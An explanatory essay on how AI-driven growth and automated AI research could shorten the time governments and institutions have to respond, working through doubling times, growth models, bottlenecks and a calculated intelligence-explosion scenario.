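# How fast AI-driven growth could shorten the time available for human institutions to respond

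## Doubling times and response windows

Economists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree about how much AI could speed up economic growth and technological change. If the speed-up is large, governments, regulators and courts would have less time to notice a problem, decide what to do and act. How much less time they would have depends on how fast the economy, technology or AI itself grows, and on how long the institution takes to respond.

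A safety rule might take five years to go from first proposal to coming into force. In an economy that doubles every 23 years, close to the pace of the world economy today, yearly output grows by about 16% in that time, so the rule takes effect in an economy much like the one its drafters studied. In an economy that doubles every year, output is 32 times larger after the same five years, and about 97% of it has been added since the rule was proposed.

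### Growth rates and doubling times

The doubling time of a quantity is the time it takes to double. A quantity that grows at a yearly rate g is (1 + g)^t times its starting size after t years. Setting that expression equal to 2 and solving for t gives the formula:

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years

Here ln is the natural logarithm and g is a fraction, so that 3% is 0.03.

| Yearly growth | Doubling time | Size after five years, starting from 1 |
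|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 years | 1.16 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 1.61 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 3.71 |
| 100% | 1 year | 32 |

Doubling times of less than a year are hard to picture as yearly percentages. A quantity that doubles every month is 4,096 times larger after twelve months.

World output once took centuries to double and now takes 20 to 25 years, according to the host of Hear This Idea's *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI* (2024), an interview with a researcher then at the institute Epoch AI. Explosive growth means that world output grows by about 30% a year or more, roughly ten times the recent rate. The podcast host used a lower threshold, a doubling in five years or less, which takes only about 15% a year.

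*The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate between the economist Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu, considers whether AI could raise growth to at least ten times the past century's average for at least a decade. Output per person grew by about 2% a year in the twentieth century, so Clancy calculated that a decade of 20% growth would bring about 90 years' worth of progress. Besiroglu put the chance of such growth at 65% once AI automates the vast majority of human tasks, while Clancy put it at 10% to 20%.

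### Exponential and super-exponential growth

Growth at a constant percentage rate is exponential, and its doubling time never changes. Growth is super-exponential when the growth rate rises, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. In the table below, an exponential quantity and a super-exponential quantity both start at 1 and first double after eight years. The exponential quantity then keeps doubling every eight years, while each doubling of the super-exponential quantity takes half as long as the last.

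| Size reached | Exponential | Super-exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | year 8 | year 8 |
| 4 | year 16 | year 12 |
| 8 | year 24 | year 14 |
| 16 | year 32 | year 15 |
| 32 | year 40 | year 15.5 |

In year 12 of the super-exponential case, the next three doublings take three and a half years in total. An official who plans from past experience might expect them to take twelve, because the latest doubling took four.

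The doublings in the super-exponential column take 8, 4, 2, 1 and so on years. Their total never exceeds 16 years, so on paper the quantity passes every finite size before year 16. This is called a finite-time singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) showed that super-exponential growth does not always end this way. The usual model of AI that improves AI is the equation dA/dt = k·A^p, in which A is capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k and p are constants. Growth is exponential when p equals 1, and A becomes infinite at a definite date when p is any amount above 1. The model has no case between these two because of the form of its equation. If capability instead follows dA/dt = k·A·ln A, it eventually overtakes every exponential but never becomes infinite in finite time. Starting from 2, with a first doubling of eight years, the next doublings would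 take about 4.7, 3.3 and 2.6 years, and the total time would keep growing without limit as the doublings continued.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. Something stops the growth earlier, just as a population growing exponentially levels off when it runs out of space. A model that reaches infinity (a singularity) can still fit well for a short time, and capability may rise by many orders of magnitude in that time, so an institution can run out of time to respond even if no singularity occurs.

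Davidson, Halperin and colleagues use "explosive" to mean super-exponential in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*. The definition above is based on the rate of growth instead, so an economy that grows at a steady 30% is explosive even though its growth is only exponential. Growth can also be super-exponential without being explosive, as it is in an economy while its growth rate rises from 3% to 4%.

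### Output, technology and AI capability

Discussions of "AI-driven growth" often fail to distinguish between economic output, technological progress and AI capability. Output is the value of the goods and services an economy produces in a year. Technological progress is new knowledge that lets people produce more, or something new, with the same labour and machines. AI capability is the range of tasks AI systems can do and how well they do them. Each has its own doubling time, and a short doubling time for AI capability does not imply a short one for the economy.

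History gives some support for treating doubling times and response windows separately. Clancy pointed out that electricity, industrial chemistry and the computer each remade the material world, yet growth in the United States stayed near 2% a year for more than a century, which is a doubling every 35 years. Besiroglu replied that none of those inventions could substitute for human labour in general, as advanced AI might. He added that the computation used to train AI systems had doubled every six months over the previous decade. That is twenty doublings in ten years, while income per person growing at 2% a year rises by about a fifth. Computation is only an input to AI, but the comparison gives an idea of how much faster the technology can change than the economy.

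AI capability is also the hardest of the three to measure. One measure, from the nonprofit METR, is the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length at first doubled about every seven months, and has doubled about every three months since 2024. Other measures combine many tests into an index. An index has no natural zero, so "twice as capable" has no clear meaning on it, although the speed at which the index rises can double.

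For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that the test scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That estimate amounts to about two years of progress at the old pace in one year.

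The estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

A large gain in productivity can produce a much smaller gain in the pace of progress. In the same assessment, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said in informal polls and interviews that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but the models were improving only about twice as fast. Some of the difference may be exaggeration and some may be delay, since the newest model had had little time to affect results.

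Chan and colleagues concede that even AI systems superior to humans in general might not speed up technological progress much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and compliance with regulation all take time. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly separates the improvement of models from its wider effects, which depend on whether firms and people use the models. Economists study separately whether an explosion in AI capability would lead to an explosion in output, and Whitfill and Wu (2025) cite work on this question in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

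The economist Noah Smith argued in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* that a technology usually does little for productivity until it is useful enough to adopt, and then quickly transforms its part of the economy. If he is right, steady progress in AI could still produce sudden jumps in productivity in particular industries.

The relevant doubling time for an institution is that of whatever causes the harm. A rule against AI-assisted hacking has to keep up with AI capability, while a programme for workers who lose their jobs has to keep up with adoption by employers, which may be much slower.

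### The response window and the lag

The response window is the time between the first usable warning of a development and the point of no return, after which a response no longer changes the outcome. The institutional lag is the time an institution needs to recognise a problem, decide, put the decision into force and see it take effect. A response arrives in time only if the lag is no longer than the window.

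Suppose the five-year rule has to be in force before some harmful activity quadruples from its size at the first warning, which takes two doublings. If the activity doubles every 23.4 years, the window is about 47 years, and the rule takes effect about four decades before the window closes. If it doubles every year, the window is two years and the rule is three years late. Real cases are harder to work out because nobody knows in advance how many doublings separate the warning from the point of no return, and because institutions' lags vary a great deal.

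A response window opens when institutions receive a usable warning, which may come well after the development has begun. Chan and colleagues observe that AI companies first use their most advanced systems internally, so much of the evidence on automated AI research exists only inside those companies. For example, after seeing Anthropic's non-public data, METR judged that the risk report the company published in August 2026 "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported. A regulator that relied on the public report would have begun to respond late or underestimated how fast development was accelerating.

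The end of the window can be as hard to see as its start. According to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared the moment when AI progress outruns human control to falling into a black hole, where someone who crosses the edge notices nothing at the time but can never come back. The point of no return also differs between institutions. A company might still be able to switch off a system after it is too late for a legislature, which would first have to pass a law.

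The lag can also change, because AI may speed up the response as well as shorten the window. How much it does so varies by field. In computer security, attack and defence are both largely digital, so Chan and colleagues think that defenders could keep pace, though slow human organisations may still hold them back. Keeping pace is harder in biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer vaccines.

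### Why the question became pressing in 2026

Chan and colleagues' 2026 paper is about an intelligence explosion, a sharp acceleration of AI progress caused by AI itself, which would compress years of advances into months or less. In one illustrative calculation, the pace of progress rises tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. Speculative essays had already raised this worry, but the paper's 22 authors include senior industry researchers Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, as well as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The three industry researchers signed in a personal capacity, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

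The paper argues that progress during such an explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so governments would have to prepare measures beforehand and activate them as evidence comes in. Legal and physical safeguards can take years to set up, and once an explosion begins, "the window for action may close". According to the paper, the productivity gains from automated AI research have not yet reached the level needed to start one, though newer systems are probably approaching it.

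Smith's essay sums up the case of those who doubt that an explosion is near. Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that AI could automate only short pieces of the research process, that each further step would demand far more computing power and money, and that there was no sign yet of faster progress. METR's finding two months later counts against the last claim, at least for one company, but is weaker evidence against the other two. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated, but they find that each unit of it has cost more than the one before, and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Smith reduces the dispute to whether AI will get better at finding ideas faster than ideas get harder to find, and he thinks it is too early to know.

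## How growth models turn automation into faster doubling of output

Growth models explain an economy's output in terms of its labour, its technology and its capital, which includes machines, buildings, computers and other equipment. People can build more capital by saving part of each year's output, but they cannot build more workers in the same way. AI could have large effects in these models because it would let people build labour too.

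### Machines that replace labour

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, bring the main models together in one framework. They revised the paper in September 2025 and published it in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026. In their account, capital and labour now complement each other, so a second excavator adds little without a second driver. Because people can accumulate excavators but not drivers, output per person grows in the long run only as fast as technology makes workers more productive. In developed countries that has been about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution.

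Suppose that machines could do every job, including the building of more machines. Labour would no longer limit output, and the capital stock K would grow according to

dK/dt = sAK − dK

Here s is the share of output that people save and invest, A is the yearly output of one unit of capital, and the d on the right-hand side is the share of capital that wears out each year. Dividing by K gives a growth rate of sA − d. A is constant, so technology does not improve.

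If a capital stock of 100 produces output worth 100 a year and people save half of that output, they add 50 units of new capital while 10% of the old stock wears out. A year later, the capital stock and annual output are both 140. The economy grows by 40% a year and doubles about every two years, even without new inventions.

The result depends heavily on how fast machines can reproduce themselves. With depreciation at 10%, other values of s and A give very different doubling times:

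| Saving rate | Yearly output per unit of capital | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 40% | 2.1 years |
| 25% | 1 | 15% | 5.0 years |
| 50% | 1/3 | 6.7% | 10.7 years |
| 25% | 1/3 | −1.7% | none |

If technology also improves, so that A rises, growth becomes super-exponential. In Trammell and Korinek's illustration, the number of robots doubles in the first year and triples in the second. Under standard assumptions about investors, the saving rate cannot fall fast enough to stop the acceleration, even if people save less as they grow richer.

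Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, tried to estimate whether real prices could support such growth. They treated AI systems as digital workers that firms can buy, held technology fixed, and calculated the highest price per worker at which output would still grow by more than 30% a year. At a saving rate of 20%, which Western countries have reached in the past, that price is about $15,000. They estimate that a digital worker would actually cost about the same, if AI software needs as much computation as a human brain and the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second.

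The margin is thin. Higher estimates put the brain at 10^16 operations a second, which raises the cost tenfold and makes explosive growth unlikely at 2023 prices. But hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, so a tenfold fall would take a little over eight years. The cost estimate also leaves out robots, which the digital workers would need for physical jobs.

Machines also need land, minerals and energy, which nobody can reproduce at will. Trammell and Korinek show that with a fixed stock of land, adding machines cannot keep output growing unless technology also keeps improving. If owners of natural resources receive 5% of all income, long-run growth after automation is 20 times the rate of technological progress (1/0.05). When capital earns a third of income, roughly its share before automation, growth is about 1.5 times that rate. With technological progress of 1%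 a year, output would therefore grow by 20% a year instead of 1.5%, and would double in under four years instead of 47.

### Automated research and increasing returns

Paul Romer's 1990 growth theory treats technology as a product of research. Unlike a machine, an idea can serve any number of factories at once. With existing ideas, twice as many factories and workers can make about twice as much, so if the ideas also improve, output more than doubles. Economists call this increasing returns.

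Charles Jones's 1995 model adds that ideas get harder to find:

growth rate of technology = c · L^λ / A^β

In this equation A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and a larger β (beta) means ideas get harder to find more quickly. With a fixed number of researchers, progress slows as A rises. Technology keeps growing steadily only if the number of researchers keeps growing, and its long-run growth rate is λ/β times the growth rate of that number. The model is called "semi-endogenous" because research produces growth inside the model, but the long-run rate depends on population growth, which comes from outside it.

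Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that λ/β is about one third for the American economy. At that ratio, doubling the number of researchers would eventually raise productivity by about 26%, since 2^(1/3) is about 1.26.

If machines replace both workers and researchers, the economy can use higher output to build more machines for both jobs. Suppose it doubles its stock of machines in factories and laboratories. Output doubles even with the old technology, and the extra research eventually raises it another 26%. Output is then about 2.5 times its old level, so people can invest 2.5 times as much in the next round, and each round goes faster than the one before. This does not happen today because doubling output does not double the number of workers or researchers.

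Erdil and Besiroglu think a similar loop operated for much of history, when better technology fed more people and more people had more ideas. Growth stopped accelerating in the twentieth century as population growth slowed in richer countries. This fit with history supports the model, although economists dispute how reliable the figures for distant centuries are.

The loop does not require complete automation. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in 2017 that partial automation can be enough, and Trammell and Korinek state the condition as

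ξ / (1 − α) > β

Here, a 1% rise in capital raises output by α (alpha) percent and the growth rate of technology by ξ (xi) percent. Better technology raises output, which pays for more capital, which raises output again. Dividing by 1 − α accounts for this reinvestment. If the left side is larger than β, growth accelerates towards a singularity. If it is smaller, growth slows unless the population grows.

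If β is 3 and ξ is 1, as it would be if machines did all research without duplicating one another's work, the condition holds when α is above two thirds. Erdil and Besiroglu find nearly the same threshold, 0.68. In the simplest version of the model, α is the share of production tasks that machines do, so a singularity would require automating all research and about two thirds of production. That version assumes that no single task can hold up all the others, an assumption that Baumol effects, discussed below, call into question.

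Automating research but not production has less certain effects. Trammell and Korinek find that, with λ/β at one third and a constant population, automating research would not sustain exponential growth. If the population grew by 1% a year, automating research would raise the long-run growth rate of technology only from 0.33% to 0.5%.

The transition could still be fast. By one calculation, the stock of Nvidia chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software matched the human brain in ability and efficiency. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world, and this computing capacity has doubled about every ten months. A burst of research might also lead sooner to machines that can take over production, making an otherwise temporary acceleration permanent.

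The ratio of one third may also be too low for automated research. As more people became researchers, their average ability probably fell, whereas a company could run many copies of its best AI system. A 2024 estimate by Ekerdt and Wu that corrects for the fall in ability puts the ratio at about three fifths. The ratio may be about 5 in semiconductors alone, and some estimates for AI software are above 1.

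Other theories of growth leave less room for acceleration. If experiments have to be done in sequence, adding researchers beyond a certain number helps little, and technological progress has a maximum speed. Competition may also limit the speed, because firms pay for research when they expect to stay ahead of their rivals for a time, and the investment would not be profitable if rivals could overtake them within weeks. Trammell and Korinek note that economists cannot easily tell from past data which theory is right.

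### The arithmetic of accelerating growth

A single equation can represent the feedback from output to investment and research and back to output:

dY/dt = aY^(1+φ)

In the equation dY/dt = aY^(1+φ), Y is yearly output, a is a constant and φ (phi) is the strength of the feedback. Ord applied an equation of the same form to AI capability, with p in place of 1 + φ. Dividing both sides by Y gives a growth rate of aY^φ, so every doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^φ. If φ is 0.5, the growth rate rises by about 41% with each doubling.

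If output starts out growing at rate g, it becomes infinite after 1/(φg) years. With an illustrative φ of 0.5, this takes about 67 years for an economy that starts at 3% growth and less than seven years for one that starts at 30%.

| Doubling of output | Starting at 3% growth | Starting at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| First | 19.5 years | 1.95 years |
| Second | 13.8 years | 1.38 years |
| Third | 9.8 years | 0.98 years |
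| Fourth | 6.9 years | 0.69 years |
| Fifth | 4.9 years | 0.49 years |
| All later doublings | 11.8 years | 1.18 years |
| Total | 66.7 years | 6.67 years |

The economy that starts at 3% takes 60 of its 67 years to reach 30% growth. An institution that waited for 30% growth before responding would have let nine tenths of the time pass. The total also depends on φ, which nobody can measure in advance. Halving φ to 0.25 doubles the time to 133 years.

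As with Ord's equation, output could not actually become infinite, because energy and land are finite. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that energy use could grow about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and that built-up land could grow roughly a hundredfold. Starting from 30% growth, output in the equation passes 100 times its original level after six years.

### Baumol effects

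Economists who expect slower growth usually point to tasks that machines cannot yet do. William Baumol observed that when productivity rises quickly in some activities and slowly in others, the slow ones take up a growing share of spending and limit growth across the economy. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces most of the disagreement to these bottlenecks, which many economists call weak links.

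Suppose that output requires two tasks, design and construction, in the following way:

output = 1 / (1/design + 1/construction)

AI makes design ever more productive, while people go on constructing at the old pace.

| Design | Construction | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 2 | 1.82 |
| 200 | 2 | 1.98 |
| unlimited | 2 | 2.00 |

Even if design doubled every month, output would never exceed 2. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses a more general version of this formula. Its key parameter is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another and is one half in this example. Whenever the elasticity is below 1, every task is essential, and one scarce task limits output however abundant the others become.

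The ceiling is higher if workers can change jobs. If the designers were half of the workforce and all moved into construction, construction and the ceiling would both rise to 4. Erdil and Besiroglu give a general formula. For an elasticity of one half, the ceiling is 1/f² times the original output, where f is the share of tasks that machines cannot do. Output can rise fourfold if f is a half and a hundredfold if f is a tenth.

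A hundredfold rise is between six and seven doublings, so output could still grow very fast for a time before reaching a ceiling. If the rise took ten years, output would grow by 58% a year. If it took forty, output would grow by about 12% a year and double every six years. The calculation assumes practically unlimited machine labour on the automated tasks, which Erdil and Besiroglu admit is generous. They estimated that the world's computing hardware in 2023 could run at most 100 million simulated workers.

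A more basic reply is that the ceiling rises as machines take over more tasks. With an elasticity of one half and enough machines, automating 1% of the *remaining* tasks each year raises the ceiling by about 2% a year, close to the growth rate of the past century. Aghion, Jones and Jones used this kind of result to explain how growth can stay steady while automation continues. Automating about 12% of the remaining tasks each year would raise the ceiling by nearly 30% a year.

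The timing is different if firms automate a fixed share of the *original* tasks each year. At one percentage point a year, growth in the same example starts at 2%, is about 4% when half the tasks remain unautomated, and reaches 23% when only a tenth remain. Automating the last tasks raises growth the most because they hold back everything else. Growth could therefore look harmless for decades and then accelerate sharply, even if automation proceeds at a steady pace.

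If automation outpaces the building of machines, labour can stop being the scarce input even before machines can do everything. Firms would have too few machines for all the tasks that machines could do, so people would still do some of them. An extra machine would take over work from a person, and growth would again depend on how fast machines can produce more machines. Trammell and Korinek note that growth would follow the capital-only model for as long as this shortage lasted.

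In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones accepts that automating intelligence may accelerate growth but expects weak links to delay most of the gain. He observes that computers can invert matrices at great speed, but people still decide which matrix to invert. Personal computers give people 100 million times as many transistors as they had in the 1970s but have not made them 100 million times as productive. Jones concludes that machines must take over the vast majority of weak links before growth accelerates. In *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Conversable Economist considers these arguments strong reasons to expect only modest effects for at least a decade or two.

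Jones also warns that weak links may make the risks arrive sooner even as they delay the benefits, because damage to one link can cause serious harm. For example, an AI system that is superhuman only at software could help someone attack the financial system.

### Three calibrated models

The equations allow almost any outcome, so economists have tried to estimate their parameters from data. Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87% of US growth in total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950. Most of the gain came from moving tasks from people, whose productivity rises slowly, to machines, whose productivity has risen at least three percentage points a year faster.

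They then simulated two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation in the private business sector, yearly growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. At that rate output doubles in 28 years, compared with 35 years at 2%. If AI makes the whole economy automate as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite, but not until around 2060. Growth accelerates in both cases because automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation, but it becomes explosive only when machines take over the last weak links.

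The estimates are preliminary. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research which tasks firms had automated in each year, a measurement they call heroic. The slow result also depends on the assumption that AI spreads from task to task at about the pace of earlier technologies. That assumption is a reasonable baseline, but people who expect explosive growth reject it.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) produces faster growth from similar ingredients. It combines a model of how computation and better algorithms improve AI, a rule for how many tasks AI can then automate, and an economic model that determines investment. Building up capital quickly costs extra. The default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, so the model includes Baumol effects.

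*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) describes default simulations in which growth may exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires AI that can do about 50% to 70% of tasks. These shares count all the tasks AI can do, though firms may not yet have handed all of them over.

The formula for the ceiling helps explain the first figure. At GATE's default elasticity, making 30% of tasks practically free raises the ceiling on output about two and a half times. Growth averages about 20% a year if that happens within five years, but only 3% if it takes thirty. GATE's high growth rates therefore depend on very rapid automation as well as weak bottlenecks.

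Automation is so rapid in the model because investment is very large. The model's optimal investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion, about fifty times OpenAI's entire $500 billion Stargate commitment. The default simulations also gave growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho considered extremely unlikely. They offer several possible explanations for the gap between optimal and actual investment, including the difficulty of automating physical work and the possibility that the model is wrong in ways that investors can see.

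Tests of the result added three obstacles at once: AI developers captured only part of the value of their research, investors faced a 50% chance that AI would never automate more than 30% of tasks, and workers could not change tasks. Growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, and it became explosive near full automation. The acceleration is therefore fairly robust within the model, though the tests do not cover firms' slow adoption of new technology. The model also omits some forces that would make growth faster, such as productivity improvements outside AI.

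Davidson and colleagues get the fastest result, using a model with several research sectors and two feedback loops. In the technological loop, better technology in one sector makes research more productive in that sector and in others. In the economic loop, better technology raises output, which funds more research. Growth becomes super-exponential if the two loops together are stronger than the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

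Suppose, in a simplified example with a single sector, that each 1% improvement in technology makes further progress harder, so research input has to rise by 3% to keep up the pace. The same improvement raises research input by 2% through better AI tools and by another 1.5% through higher output, which finances more research. Progress speeds up because the two feedback loops together add 3.5%, although neither would be enough alone.

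Davidson and colleagues calibrated a simple simulation to recent trends in AI progress. With full automation of software research and 5% automation in the other sectors, the model reaches a singularity within six years. They also find that this result holds despite bottlenecks if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. The simulation assumes that software research is already fully automated, so the six years do not start from today. Rapid progress in software might also end before machines had taken over enough of the other tasks.

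One simulation gives 2.5% growth in 2075 and another gives a singularity in six years, largely because they assume different speeds of automation. All the models allow for explosive growth, but economic data alone can't establish how soon AI will be able to do the remaining tasks. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same economists, includes both an extreme scenario and a modest one that adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030.

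### Scarce inputs, demand and other objections

Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine arguments against explosive growth and judged how likely the obstacle in each was to prevent it if AI could substitute for most human labour.

| Objection | Main reply | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | The incentives to use it are very strong, and training gets cheaper | Unlikely |
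| Land, energy or capital runs short | The use of land and energy could still grow about a hundredfold | Unlikely |
| Automation takes many decades | Even a slow transition would probably take 30 to 40 years | Unlikely |
| Unreliable AI needs human supervision | Supervision would have to cover a large share of tasks | Unlikely |
| Research is harder than expected | More digital workers could raise output without new ideas | Very unlikely |
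| Official statistics miss the growth | Past estimates of output show little systematic error | Unlikely |
| People prefer human providers | The preference probably covers only 5% to 10% of tasks | Very unlikely |
| Earlier inventions did not speed up growth | None of them could replace labour in general | Very unlikely |
| Physics limits production | The limits are very far away | Very unlikely |

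The objection about scarce inputs deserves more weight than the table suggests. Erdil and Besiroglu first estimated, from the history of past accelerations, a 40% chance that some new bottleneck would appear before growth became ten times faster. They lowered that estimate after examining land, energy and capital one by one, but this method would not reveal a bottleneck that nobody has thought of. Their precedent for rapid investment is China, which sustained growth of about 10% a year with peaks of about 15%. China could adopt technology and equipment that already existed elsewhere, while the world economy would have to grow at twice that peak rate without an example to copy.

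Demand could limit growth if people want some services only from other people. Audiences still pay to watch human chess players although computers play better, and Korinek expects a similar preference in child care, sport, the arts and religion. The ceiling formula applies here too, with f as the share of tasks that customers want people to do. If f were a quarter and the elasticity one third, output could still rise eightfold, which is three doublings. Growth would average 30% a year if those doublings took about eight years.

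The reply to the first objection relies partly on British history. Britain banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery during the Industrial Revolution, but smugglers evaded the bans, and Parliament had repealed them by the 1840s. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that regulation might delay explosive growth but would probably not prevent it this century. A ten-year delay would still be valuable to governments that need time to respond.

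If nine independent objections each had a 10% chance of preventing explosive growth, the chance that at least one did so would be 61%. Erdil and Besiroglu think the true figure is lower than this calculation suggests, because the objections tend to succeed or fail together. If highly capable AI were good at getting around one bottleneck, it would probably be good at getting around others.

They conclude that if AI can do nearly all human work by the end of this century, explosive growth by then is about as likely as not, and that a probability below 20% would be unreasonably low. They advise against high confidence either way, because every growth model here describes an economy in which machines do work that only people have done so far.

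## How automated AI research could speed up AI progress

AI companies may automate their own research before most other work, because it takes place almost entirely on computers, much of it has clear measures of success, and the companies have detailed data on how their staff do it. If AI systems do the research, and the results make them better at it, progress could accelerate without more people or hardware.

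### The feedback loop

A software intelligence explosion would come from better algorithms, data and code, without any additional computing hardware. Improvements in software could set off an explosion sooner than improvements in chips, because a company can use a better AI system for research almost immediately, while a better chip design usually needs years of manufacturing and construction.

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. Leading companies now employ thousands. The estimate applies only once AI systems match expert researchers, and only if such systems cost no more to run than today's. It divides the number of tokens OpenAI has enough computing power to generate in a day, about 10^13, by the number an AI system might use to do a day's research (tokens are the words and word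 fragments that AI systems read and write). The второй figure, about 500,000, comes from a test of research skills in which AI systems worked for up to eight hours, a working day for a person.

Whether progress then accelerates depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Chan and colleagues use a version of Jones's research equation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software and E is research effort. As before, λ measures how much extra effort speeds up discovery, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

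Once AI does all the research, better software also means more research effort. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. A company could instead use the gain to make each AI researcher more capable, and Chan and colleagues assume that this would add just as much effort, though they call the assumption potentially questionable. In both cases E = kA, where k is a constant. Substituting this into the equation gives

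dA/dt = c · A^(1+λ−β)

where c stands for k^λ. Dividing by A gives a growth rate of c · A^(λ−β), which rises as software improves if λ is larger than β. The condition for acceleration is therefore

r = λ/β > 1

The ratio r is called the returns to research effort. It is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) explains the threshold for accelerating growth with a simple system that turns 200 units of input into 20 units of output. The system reinvests a tenth of its output, or 2 units, so its inputs grow by 1%. Once inputs have doubled to 400, growing by 1% takes 4 units. Whether growth accelerates depends on r, the number of times output doubles when inputs double. If r is 1, output has doubled to 40, so the system reinvests 4 units and growth stays at 1%. If r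 is 2, output has doubled twice, to 80, so the system reinvests 8 units and growth rises to 2%.

### A tenfold pace in 17 months

Chan and colleagues put λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, so r is about 1.4 and the exponent λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, because software improvements have recently doubled the efficiency of AI training about that often. The first doubling begins when AI has fully automated the research.

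| Doubling | Length in months | Months since full automation |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Second | 3.4 | 7.9 |
| Third | 2.6 | 10.5 |
| Fourth | 2.0 | 12.5 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 14.0 |
| Sixth | 1.1 | 15.1 |
| Seventh | 0.9 | 16.0 |
| Eighth | 0.7 | 16.7 |
| Ninth | 0.5 | 17.2 |

The growth rate reaches ten times its starting level after log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5, doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine and add the lengths with the formula for a geometric series:

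4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks. The pace triples over the first twelve and a half months, then more than triples again in the next five.

If the doublings continued forever, their total length would be 4.5/(1 − 0.76), or about 19 months. Once the pace had risen tenfold, infinitely many more doublings would fit into the next two months. The twentieth doubling would take about 18 hours and the thirtieth little more than an hour, but training a leading AI system now takes three months or more. The model must therefore fail before month 19, though we can't tell from the equation how long before. The early rows of the table are more reliable than the late ones because they describe growth closest to what researchers have observed. Even for the early rows, Chan and colleagues caution that economists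 have mostly tested such equations on technologies that improve by a few percent a year.

### How uncertain r is

The values of λ and β are averages of central estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made in 2025 for three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, with very wide 90% intervals (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21). Two of the three intervals include values below 1, at which progress slows after automation.

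If r is 0.7 and β is still 1.01, λ is about 0.71, and each doubling takes 23% longer than the one before. The first still takes 4.5 months, but the ninth takes about two years, and all nine together take nine years instead of 17 months.

Even if r is below 1, there could be a short burst of fast progress. Millions of AI researchers might multiply the pace as soon as they started work, and the calculation doesn't include that jump. If the pace rose fivefold at the start and r were 0.7, nine doublings would take about 22 months, though by the end progress would be slower than it is today. An institution that takes five years to respond could find such a burst as hard to handle as an explosion.

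The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference λ − β. If λ and β were both half as large, r would be the same, but the exponent λ − β would be halved. Reaching the tenfold pace would then take about 32 months, nearly twice as long.

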